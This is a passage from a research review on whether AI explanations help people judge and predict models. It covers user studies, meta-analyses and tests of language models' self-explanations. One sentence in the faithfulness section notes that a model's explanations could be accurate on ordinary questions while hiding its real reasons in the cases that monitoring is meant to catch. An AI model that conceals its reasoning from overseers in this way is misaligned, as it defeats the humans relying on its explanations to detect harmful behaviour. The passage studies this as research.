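People who predicted the AI's output trusted and preferred the similar meals, while people who made decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. But the decision makers caught the AI's mistakes more often with the similar meals (p = 0.01). Choosing a version based on users' preferences, even during the real task, would therefore have left them worse at spotting errors.

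Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation in either task. But the results of the two tasks conflict on people's ratings and their handling of wrong advice, and the prediction scores did not indicate this conflict.

The proxy task also had a weakness of the kind discussed under simulatability. Participants could see the true fat content of each meal, so anyone who always predicted that the AI would be right would have scored 75 per cent. The average score was 64 per cent, which suggests that people sometimes predicted that the AI would be wrong without having learned much about when it failed.

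In the decision task, accuracy was 46 per cent without the AI, 68 per cent with its advice alone and 74 per cent with advice and explanations. The explanations improved accuracy (p = 0.02), though the comparison groups were small and the AI alone would have scored 75 per cent. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. The experiments covered only two kinds of explanation and one subject area, so they show that a proxy task can mislead but not how often it does.

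They attribute the reversal to people avoiding mental effort when they can. Predicting an AI's decision from its explanation requires studying the explanation, but a person judging a meal can glance at the advice and move on. Eleven more people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. Talking through their reasoning probably made them study the explanations. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that think-aloud studies may misrepresent how people behave when nobody asks them to talk.

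### More agreement, right or wrong

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations in conditions that gave complementary performance a fair chance. They chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, so that blindly following the AI would not produce the best result. The study had 1,626 participants, all online workers. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, helped by an AI that was right on 84 per cent. Others answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, helped by an AI that was right on 65 per cent. Each condition had about 100 people. They earned money for every right answer and a bonus for high scores. On the reviews, the bonus began above 90 per cent, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

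One group worked alone and another saw the AI's answer with its confidence. The other groups also saw explanations, which came in three versions:

- an explanation of the AI's chosen answer only;
- explanations of its two most likely answers;
- an adaptive version, which added the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words chosen by LIME or phrases chosen by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, they were short arguments adapted from a preparation book. The book explained only the right answers, so the researchers wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong ones.

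The teams achieved complementary performance on all three tasks, but the explanations did not improve it. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time. They reached 89 per cent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation (p = 0.24). Adding explanations made no significant difference on book reviews (p = 0.22) or logic questions (p = 0.64) either. Explanations by a human expert did no better than those from LIME.

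The averages combine two opposite effects. Compared with showing only the AI's confidence, explaining its chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. As in the 100 cases, the gains on good advice and the losses on bad advice cancel out.

On book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on books easy to spot, so they soon learned to be wary. Explanations therefore tend to make people accept advice whether or not it is right, but this depends on whether people can see the error for themselves.

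As intended, the adaptive version made people agree with the AI less when its confidence was low, but their final accuracy did not rise significantly. To benefit from doubting the AI, people must also be able to find the right answer. Users still liked this version. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the adaptive version with expert explanations called the AI's help useful, against 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

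### Verification and cost

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. They compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. For example, finding a path through a large maze may take a long time, but if the AI draws its path, anyone can check whether it crosses a wall.

Most explanations do not let the reader check the model's answer. Highlighted words may show why a model called a film review positive, but the reader still has to read the rest of the review to know whether it is positive. A highlighted sentence that says where Einstein was born is enough to check an answer about his birthplace, provided the source is reliable. Both explanations are highlighted text, so the format does not determine whether the reader can check the answer.

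A feature attribution can sometimes reveal an error, such as when a model for lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because a model often makes mistakes for plausible reasons. A model may also be right for a bad reason, which may lead the user to reject a correct answer. Even a user who avoids that mistake has to solve the case from scratch.

Fok and Weld support their account with a list of 29 combinations of study and task. In the five where the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's advice, the team achieved complementary performance. In 21 of the other 24, it did not. In the remaining three it did, but so did people who saw only the AI's advice and confidence. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, so the list is more an illustration of their account than a test of it.

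*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, argues that people weigh the effort of checking the AI, or of doing the task themselves, against what they gain from a right answer. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they may well accept the AI's advice unchecked. On this view, explanations should help most when the task is hard, the explanation is easy to check, and a right answer is worth a lot.

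Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the correct one 80 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall, so a careful reader could always catch the mistake. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong advice that people accepted.

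A highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but the researchers found no such effect in mazes of 10 by 10, which people could solve at a glance. The researchers also expected a reduction in mazes of 25 by 25 and did not find one, though their estimate leaves room for a modest effect. In the large mazes, written directions such as "left, up, right" led to more overreliance than the highlighted path, and the level was no different from that with no explanation.

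In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted any wrong advice, but the sample was small, and a blue line that marks every error nearly shows people the answer. Raising the reward for each maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to understand or came with harder tasks.

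The two accounts agree about most cases, because Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree and that making checking easier helps. They differ if each is held strictly to its main claim.

| Case | If verifiability decides | If cost and benefit decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path drawn on a small maze | Helps, since people can check it | No help, since solving is as cheap | No reduction in overreliance found |
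| Path written out for a large maze | Helps, since people can check it | Little help, since checking is laborious | No reduction in overreliance found |
| Higher pay, same explanation | No change | Less overreliance | Less overreliance |
| Highlighted words in a review | No help, since they don't settle the answer | Helps, if ease of reading is what counts | No gain in accuracy |

The first three rows support the cost account. The last supports verification, since the highlights were easy to read but could not show whether a review was positive. A defender of the cost account can reply that what matters is the effort of checking the answer, not of reading the explanation. That is reasonable, but it makes the cost account depend on verification too. The most plausible reading is that an explanation has to make a check possible, and that people will carry out the check only if it is worth the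 effort.

Fok and Weld propose a case that none of these studies tested. A maze has three exits, all reachable, and the task is to say which has the shortest path. The AI names one and draws the path to it. They predict no complementary performance, because people would still have to find the shortest paths to the other two exits. They do expect it if the AI draws the shortest path to every exit. On the cost account, even the single path saves some work, so with enough money at stake it might reduce overreliance a little. An experiment that varied both the number of paths drawn and the pay could distinguish the two accounts better than the existing maze experiments do.

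### The evidence across studies

The experiments on meals, reviews and mazes may not be typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances measured in standard deviations.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either comparison. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites an earlier meta-analysis that likewise found no significant difference between AI help with and without explanations.

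The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people scored 55 per cent on fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 and the team 69. On pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the team 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. If so, it is hardest to help people with an explanation on tasks they are bad at, which is where they most need one.

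*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers generative AI. They had AI agents search for, read and analyse the studies, with 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. As in the earlier work, people working with AI did better overall than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison.

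This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The result is more favorable than in 2024, but it doesn't show that explanations help people judge advice. If the AI is better than the people, anything that makes them follow it more will raise their performance. The comparison is also between different studies, so other features of the studies with explanations may be responsible. Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, and they checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

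*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the 2026 study of advice about cars, varied the explanations directly, and its results suggest that explanations make people more likely to follow advice. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people saw one combined piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when they also saw what the system had concluded from each kind of input. But people overrode 40.0 per cent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them (p = 0.515). The explanations did not measurably change people's resistance to bad advice, whereas in some of the earlier experiments they had weakened it.

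Most of this evidence comes from laypeople, and experts might use explanations differently. They can compare a model's reasons with their own knowledge, as the employees of the fashion company did, and they have more to lose from a mistake. The meta-analyses provide only indirect evidence on this. The 2024 one found that the type of participant made no significant difference. The 2026 one found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did (p < 0.001), but "other people" is a broad group, and the result concerns help from AI in general, not explanations. Fok and Weld's list includes studies of sepsis treatment and fraud detection, both professional tasks, and neither found complementary performance. We would expect this from their account, since a doctor cannot verify a treatment recommendation from a list of important features any more than a layperson can, though she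 may notice more of the absurd recommendations.

### What a simulation test leaves out

People who take a model's advice need to know whether it is right, and simulation tests do not measure whether they can tell. Being able to predict the model helps them judge this only if they can also recognise the cases it handles badly, which participants in the apartment-price experiments often failed to do.

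A simulation test also makes people study the explanation, which a real decision does not. The experiments on meals and mazes suggest that many busy users will not study an explanation unless checking is easy or they would lose something by making a mistake. The better an explanation does in simulation tests, the more its designer may be tempted to overlook this.

A human-grounded study that tests only simulation can be evidence that people have learned to predict the model, but not that they will make better decisions with it. An explanation that shows no benefit in simulation may still improve decisions. In the experiment with meals, two explanations with the same prediction score differed in how well people corrected the AI's mistakes.

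Predicting a model's behaviour is closer to the real aim of people who inspect models than of people who take their advice. An auditor who wants to know how a lending model will treat applicants with irregular incomes has to predict what it will do in cases it has not yet decided. Fok and Weld limit their criticism to decisions about single cases, and think that explanations may be more useful for debugging and audits. A loan officer already sees the model's recommendation, so for that use the same explanation has to be tested on loan decisions.

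## Can people predict a language model from its own explanations?

An auditor who wants to predict what a language model will do can ask it for a self-explanation, its own account in words of why it gave an answer. In one common form, chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. In the other, it answers first and then justifies the answer. Both read like reasons a person might give, so users don't have to learn what a weight or a heat map means.

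However, an explanation that is easy to read may not be a good guide to the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, and writes its explanation as it writes any other text. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer. They cite experiments from 2026 in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model was wrong, which may make its errors harder to notice. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) similarly argues that earlier models' explanations convinced people but may not have described the models accurately. According to *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), faithfulness varied with the model and the dataset, so people could not trust such explanations in general.

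People would rate a persuasive explanation highly whether or not it was true of the model. If they were asked to predict the answer being explained, the explanation could give that answer away, a problem called label leakage. They therefore have to use the explanation to predict the model's answers to other questions.

### Testing an explanation on new questions

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) devised a test of this kind. It measures what they call counterfactual simulatability, which is how well people can infer a model's answers to related questions from its explanation of one answer.

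In one example, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to also answer "yes" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no". The explanation was coherent and gave correct background, but it led the reader to a wrong prediction.

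The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model reads the explanation and writes new questions that it should help a reader to predict.
3. A person reads the original question, the answer and the explanation, and infers how the model would answer each new question.
4. The researchers put the new questions to the model and compare its answers with the person's.

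People disagree about what an explanation implies. Suppose a model explains that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it wasn't, since it gave no lifespan for either animal. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to infer an answer only if the explanation, together with common sense, logically implied one. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use chopsticks, while "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks. The researchers discard new questions for which the explanation implies no answer, and calculate two scores from the rest:

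precision = share of the remaining questions on which the person's inference matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the remaining questions

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader then uses the explanation to predict whether the model will say that penguins, sparrows, ostriches and parrots can fly, and that whales can sing. The reader infers "yes" for the four birds but cannot infer an answer about whales. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and parrots but "no" for penguins and ostriches, two of the reader's four inferences are correct, so precision is 0.5.

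Chen and colleagues measure similarity in three ways. The simplest divides the number of content words that two questions share by the number that appear in either. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can sparrows fly?" share one content word out of three. So does every other pair of bird questions here, which makes generality 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

Suppose instead that the explanation was "all eagles can fly" and the new questions were about bald eagles, golden eagles and harpy eagles. The model answers "yes" each time, so precision is 1. Each pair of questions shares two of four content words, so generality is 0.5. Readers can use this narrower explanation to predict every answer correctly, but it applies to fewer questions.

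Neither score depends on whether the explanation is true. In the first case, the model answered correctly about penguins, and its explanation was imprecise because it did not match that answer. If the model had wrongly answered that penguins and ostriches can fly, the same false explanation would have had a precision of 1.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Chen and colleagues tested two then-current models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on two tasks. The first was StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. In the second, the model read a post and two replies and chose the reply that people would prefer. Mechanical Turk workers inferred the answers for the first task. For the second, the researchers used GPT-4 in place of people, who often disagreed with one another. The table shows precision in per cent.

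| Task | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, justification | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Choice between replies | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's, by 5.5 points on the first task and 6.5 on the second (p < 0.002). Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between chains of thought and justifications, though they had expected chains of thought to be more precise because the model writes its answer after the reasoning. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, they made each model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision on the yes-or-no questions fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent.

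The researchers consider a precision of about 80 per cent low, since a coin toss would be right half the time. But nobody predicted the answers without an explanation, so the experiment did not measure how much the explanations helped. For example, a reader may well have expected "yes" for sparrows without reading the explanation.

People also rated how plausible the explanations were, and the ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012). Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations that people approve of may not make the explanations more precise. They argue that noise cannot account for the result, because different people's ratings of the same explanations did correlate (0.388). But that only addresses noise in the ratings. The precision scores were also noisy, because the researchers wrote only ten new questions per explanation for the first task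 and discarded about 40 per cent of them. This noise could hide a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

### Summaries and medical advice

A prediction about a yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong, but nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore breaks explanations into separate points and checks how many of them a new output reflects. For example, if a model explains that a summary should include the key event, its summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics should mention the opening ceremony. Precision is the share of such points that appear in the output.

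Six students checked GPT-4 Turbo's outputs, three for news summaries and three for answers to medical questions. The plan was to check 15 explanations for each task and form of explanation, with three new inputs per explanation. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice. Generality was about 0.5 for news and 0.20 to 0.26 for medical advice. A larger automatic test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 also found higher precision for news (0.66 to 0.93) than for medical advice (0.46 to 0.66).

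Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills, such as summarising, better than decisions that depend on knowledge. A single detail can also change medical advice. If someone with chest pain during exercise adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model may advise them to stop taking it rather than to warm up properly.

Other differences between the tasks may have contributed. The instructions required abstract explanations for the summaries and detailed ones for the medical advice, so they caused some of the difference in generality. GPT-4 Turbo split up 96 per cent of the news explanations correctly, but only 57 per cent of the medical ones. However, when the researchers gave the model its earlier explanation before it answered a new question, its output reflected every point, so a high score was possible.

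As in 2023, there was no baseline. Most news summaries mention the key event whatever the explanation says, so a precision of 0.8 may reflect what all summaries have in common. The students also only checked for points in outputs they could already see, so the experiment shows how consistently the models followed their own explanations. That consistency is necessary for predicting the models from their explanations, but the experiment did not test whether people could do so.

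### Large gains in confidence, small gains in accuracy

Hong and Roth added the missing baseline in their January 2026 experiment. They recruited 28 student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models, to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. In the first round, participants saw an original question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

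The researchers produced seven sets of follow-up questions. Language models wrote three of them, and the other four came from controlled edits, such as changing "all" to "some". The table shows the percentage of answers that people predicted correctly, with 100 questions in each set.

| Follow-up questions | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
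| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| An assumption reversed | 36 | 40 |
| A fact added | 76 | 82 |
| The key term replaced | 76 | 80 |
| A quantifier changed | 82 | 84 |
| All | 61.4 | 63.4 |

The overall gain was two percentage points, which Hong and Roth describe as modest. They report no significance test. A rough calculation that treats the two rounds as separate samples gives a margin of error of about five points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Practice may also explain some of the gain, since the round with explanations always came second.

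People's average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, even though their predictions improved little or not at all. The explanations included both chains of thought and justifications, but the results for people do not separate the two, so they do not show whether chains of thought are less likely than justifications to raise confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.

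Accuracy depended much more on the type of question than on the explanation. Many participants assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer again, which works well when the answer rarely changes. In the full set of questions, the answer stayed the same about 60 to 65 per cent of the time after an added fact, a replaced term or a changed quantifier, but only about half the time for the other types of question.

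Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that people could apply to the follow-up question. They helped less when the follow-up changed a condition and the explanation did not settle how that would affect the answer. In one item, the question is whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered "no" because the statues have the wrong shape and weight and the game would probably damage them. In the follow-up, the Oscars have been modified to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. This removes the first reason but not the second, and a reader cannot tell which has more influence on GPT-4's answer. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a convincing detail that did not determine the model's answer.

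When language models made the predictions, explanations seemed far more useful, with average gains of about 15 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 30 for GPT-3.5. Part of the difference arises because the models could decline to guess, which was scored as a wrong answer, while people had to choose. For example, when GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4's answers to questions that GPT-4 had written, chains of thought raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 47.6 to 80.7 per cent. But they also raised the share of questions it attempted from 57 to 91 per cent, and its accuracy on those rose only from 84.3 to 88.2 per cent. If each declined question counted as half right, as a coin toss would on average, the gain would fall from 33 points to 16. The same adjustment lowers GPT-4.1's gain on these questions from 15 points to 7.

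That still leaves a gap between models and people, perhaps because the models made better use of the explanations. The explanations also made the models less likely to assume that GPT-4 would repeat itself. When GPT-4's original answer was wrong, the models repeated it 20 to 30 percentage points less often with the explanations, on follow-up questions written by language models.

With explanations, Hong and Roth's participants correctly predicted only 53 per cent of the answers to questions written by language models. That is well below the 80 per cent precision in Chen and colleagues' 2023 experiment, though both studies used StrategyQA and explanations by GPT-4. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues had models write questions to fit each explanation, then discarded any that the explanation did not settle. According to the instructions that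 Hong and Roth print, the models writing their questions saw only the original question and answer, and participants had to predict every item. Precision therefore measures how often readers predict correctly when an explanation seems to settle the question, while the gain in accuracy measures how much explanations help on questions written without reference to them.

### Larger tests without people

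Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compared predictions with and without explanations on a much larger scale, using five language models as predictors. In both conditions, the predictor saw the original question, the model's answer and the new question. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

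If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, it adds 6 of the 20 percentage points available, so the normalised gain is 0.3. Gains are normalised because there is less room for improvement when a model is easy to predict.

The questions came from seven datasets, most of which contain records of people, such as patients who may have heart disease. For each record, the researchers found another in the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Pairing existing records avoids the incoherent cases that can arise when a program edits text at random. The researchers tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs.

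Self-explanations improved predictions for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The results were similar when the predictors read the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

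The averages include some seriously misleading explanations. In about 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

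In a June 2026 experiment, Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages, using 1,204 pairs of questions. For the attributions, a perturbation method found the sentence or word that had most influenced the original answer, which was then inserted into a fixed template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

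| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and word together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's own justification | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's own chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Attributions rewritten as fluent text did much worse than the quoted sentences. The choice of sentence also mattered. For Llama, the most influential sentence produced a gain of 16.9 points, compared with an average of 4.5 for a random sentence from the passage. The gain also depended on the predictor. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the predictor for Llama, the gain from the most influential sentence fell to 3.9 points, while the gain from chains of thought fell only to 17.9.

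Chains of thought did far better than justifications here, whereas the two had been about equal in the 2023 and January 2026 experiments. One possible reason is that GPT-5-mini did not see the passages, in which case any explanation that revealed their contents would have helped. Hong and Roth write that the predictor could read the passage, but the instructions they print have no place for it. A missing passage would fit their finding that about three quarters of the gain from Llama's reasoning remained when GPT-5-mini used it to predict other models. Label leakage may also have contributed. In one printed example, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model had already written in its chain of thought that the passage does not mention that office. The predictor could then easily infer that the model would give no answer.

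### From helpful to faithful

Mayne and colleagues treat their gains as evidence that self-explanations are often faithful. Their principle is that if an explanation is faithful, people or models that read it should get better at predicting the explained model's answers to similar questions. Even if this is true, it does not follow that every explanation that helps is faithful. To get from one to the other, four premises have to hold:

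1. Readers predict the model better with the explanation than without it.
2. They do so because of what the explanation reveals about this model, not about the task.
3. The test questions would have exposed a false account of the model.
4. An account that gives the right predictions describes the process that produced the answers.

There is good evidence that explanations help language models make better predictions. The evidence for people is weak, because Hong and Roth's participants gained only two points and the 2023 and 2025 experiments had no baseline. This matters more for usefulness than for faithfulness, since people could fail to use accurate information in an explanation.

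It is harder to settle how much of the information is specific to the model. Some of it is, because Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more helpful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. They take this as a sign that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. Another possibility, which assumes less, is that a model's training shapes both what it writes about heart disease and how it diagnoses it. A model that has learned to associate age with heart disease will tend to both mention age and respond to it. Its explanations would then help people predict it even if they didn't describe how it reached any particular answer.

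Test questions can expose a false explanation only if it leads to different predictions than the true one. Suppose a model's explanation for predicting a high income is the person's education, but the model actually relied on their occupation. If the two usually vary together in the test records, readers who believe the explanation will usually predict the model's answers correctly. Real records make the questions realistic, but they may include few of the unusual combinations that would reveal the difference. The dilemma with the men and women exposed GPT-5.2's explanation because the swap changed only something that should not matter under the stated principle.

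A wrong prediction doesn't prove an explanation was unfaithful either. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer per input. The reader may also lack a fact that the model used. In an example Mayne and colleagues take from the 2023 experiment, a model's explanation compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to show that the hummingbird is heavier. To predict the model's answer on whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

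The last premise is not true in general, because two different processes can produce the same answers. Mayne and colleagues compare a self-explanation to the simple models that LIME and SHAP fit to approximate a complex model's behaviour near a given input. If faithfulness means only approximating behaviour in this way, the argument doesn't need the premise, and a large gain in prediction accuracy on varied questions is direct evidence of faithfulness. But Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's actual reasoning. On their definition, better prediction supports faithfulness only indirectly, by ruling out false explanations that would have led to worse predictions.

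How much this matters depends on the use. Explanations that predict a model's loan decisions may be enough for an auditor, provided the test cases resemble the real applicants. Mayne and colleagues are also concerned with AI safety, where researchers hope to catch deceptive or harmful reasoning by reading what a model writes. An average gain offers little reassurance there, because a model's explanations could be accurate on thousands of ordinary questions and still hide its reasons in the few cases that the monitoring is meant to catch.

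## Replacing participants with formulas or models

A substitute for human participants has to rank explanations in the same order as people's performance would, even if its scores differ from theirs. Suppose explanation A raises people's accuracy by 8 points, B by 5 and C by 1. A simulated user that gains 30, 20 and 3 points would correctly lead a designer to choose A, but one that gains 4, 6 and 1 would lead the designer to choose B. The substitute should also show when none of the explanations helps, because one of them can rank first even if all three are useless.

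To check a substitute, researchers have to test the same explanations on people, and they need enough explanations to rule out a match by chance. Three explanations can be ranked in only six ways, so a substitute that ranks them at random has a one in six chance of matching people's ranking.

### Faithfulness scores and what people learn

Many of the formulas estimate faithfulness. One of them, deletion, applies ERASER's word-removal test to images. It removes pixels in order of their importance on a saliency map and records how much the network's score falls.

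Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared this score with how well people learned to predict image classifiers. They recruited 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers for three tasks:

- **Huskies:** a classifier that relied on the background, much like the one Ribeiro and colleagues had trained.
- **Leaves:** a network that told two plant families apart. People could not do this from the shape of the leaf and had to look at details such as the veins.
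- **Foxes:** a standard network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

About 240 people in each task passed the screening, which left about 30 in each of eight groups. Six groups studied images with the network's output and a saliency map, with a different mapping method for each group. Another group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of what stands out in a picture, made without using the network. Participants studied five images, predicted the output for seven new ones without maps, and repeated this twice with fresh images.

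A method's Utility score is people's accuracy after training with its maps divided by their accuracy after training without maps, combined over the three rounds. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference. With Grad-CAM on the huskies, people scored 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent, compared with 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 per cent without maps, which gives a Utility of 1.34. Scores in bold are significantly better than no maps.

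| Maps | Huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The ranking of the maps by how useful they were to people changed with the task. Plain gradients were among the least useful maps for the huskies and among the most useful for the leaves, while no map helped with the foxes. A good formula's ranking would have to change in the same way.

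Colin and colleagues found at most a weak relationship between faithfulness, as measured by the deletion score, and Utility, and it may even have been negative. For huskies and leaves, the maps that helped people least were among the most faithful. Low faithfulness also did not explain why the maps failed to help people with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues tested only six methods per task, too few to confirm their suggestion that pursuing faithfulness may make explanations less useful. The methods also produce maps that look very different, and a blurred or noisy appearance could hide a benefit of faithfulness. Deletion is a flawed measure too, because the score depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the missing pixels. Still, anyone who had chosen a map by its deletion score would probably have missed the one people learned the most from.

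Colin and colleagues then looked for a formula that would track usefulness better. How far a map can be compressed, a rough measure of its simplicity, tracked usefulness for the huskies but not clearly for the leaves. They had more success using a program that approximates human judgements to measure how alike the highlighted regions of the two categories looked. The more alike the regions were, the less the maps helped. A saliency map shows where the network found its evidence but not what it was, so if the map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know whether pointed or rounded ears matter. On the foxes, the highlighted regions were very alike for every method.

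Designers might use this measure to predict when saliency maps won't help with a particular task. It is less clear that they could use it to choose between methods for one task, since part of the correlation may come from differences between the tasks. The researchers also arrived at the measure after seeing their results, so it needs a test on new images.

A formula may also fail to produce a stable ranking. In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) ranked the pixels in photographs of happy and angry faces with three attribution methods. They showed only the highest-ranked pixels, starting at 5 per cent of the picture and rising to 60 per cent in ten steps. At each step, 62 Mechanical Turk workers said whether the face was happy or angry, or that they didn't know. For the automated version, the researchers fed the same partly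 hidden photographs to the emotion-recognition network and scored its predictions.

People did best with guided backpropagation, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation and then plain gradients. The differences were largest when about 15 per cent of the pixels were visible. No method was clearly best by the network's scores, and plain gradients sometimes came first.

The two tests measure different things. The workers had to recognise an emotion, not predict the network's output, so a method that preserved the outline of a smile would help them whether or not the network used that outline. The automated score measured whether the visible pixels were enough for the network. Biessmann and Refiano's result is a good reason not to use that score to predict which pictures people can read, but it doesn't show that the score is a bad measure of faithfulness.

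### Varying correctness alone

Real explanation methods produce maps that differ in other ways besides faithfulness, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues instead made artificial explanations that differed only in correctness. They drew jagged curves of 200 points and added a 30-point peak or valley at a random place in each. A simulated AI classified a curve as A if it had the peak and B if it had the valley. People could hardly find the peak or valley without help, because the rest of the curve also rose and fell at random.

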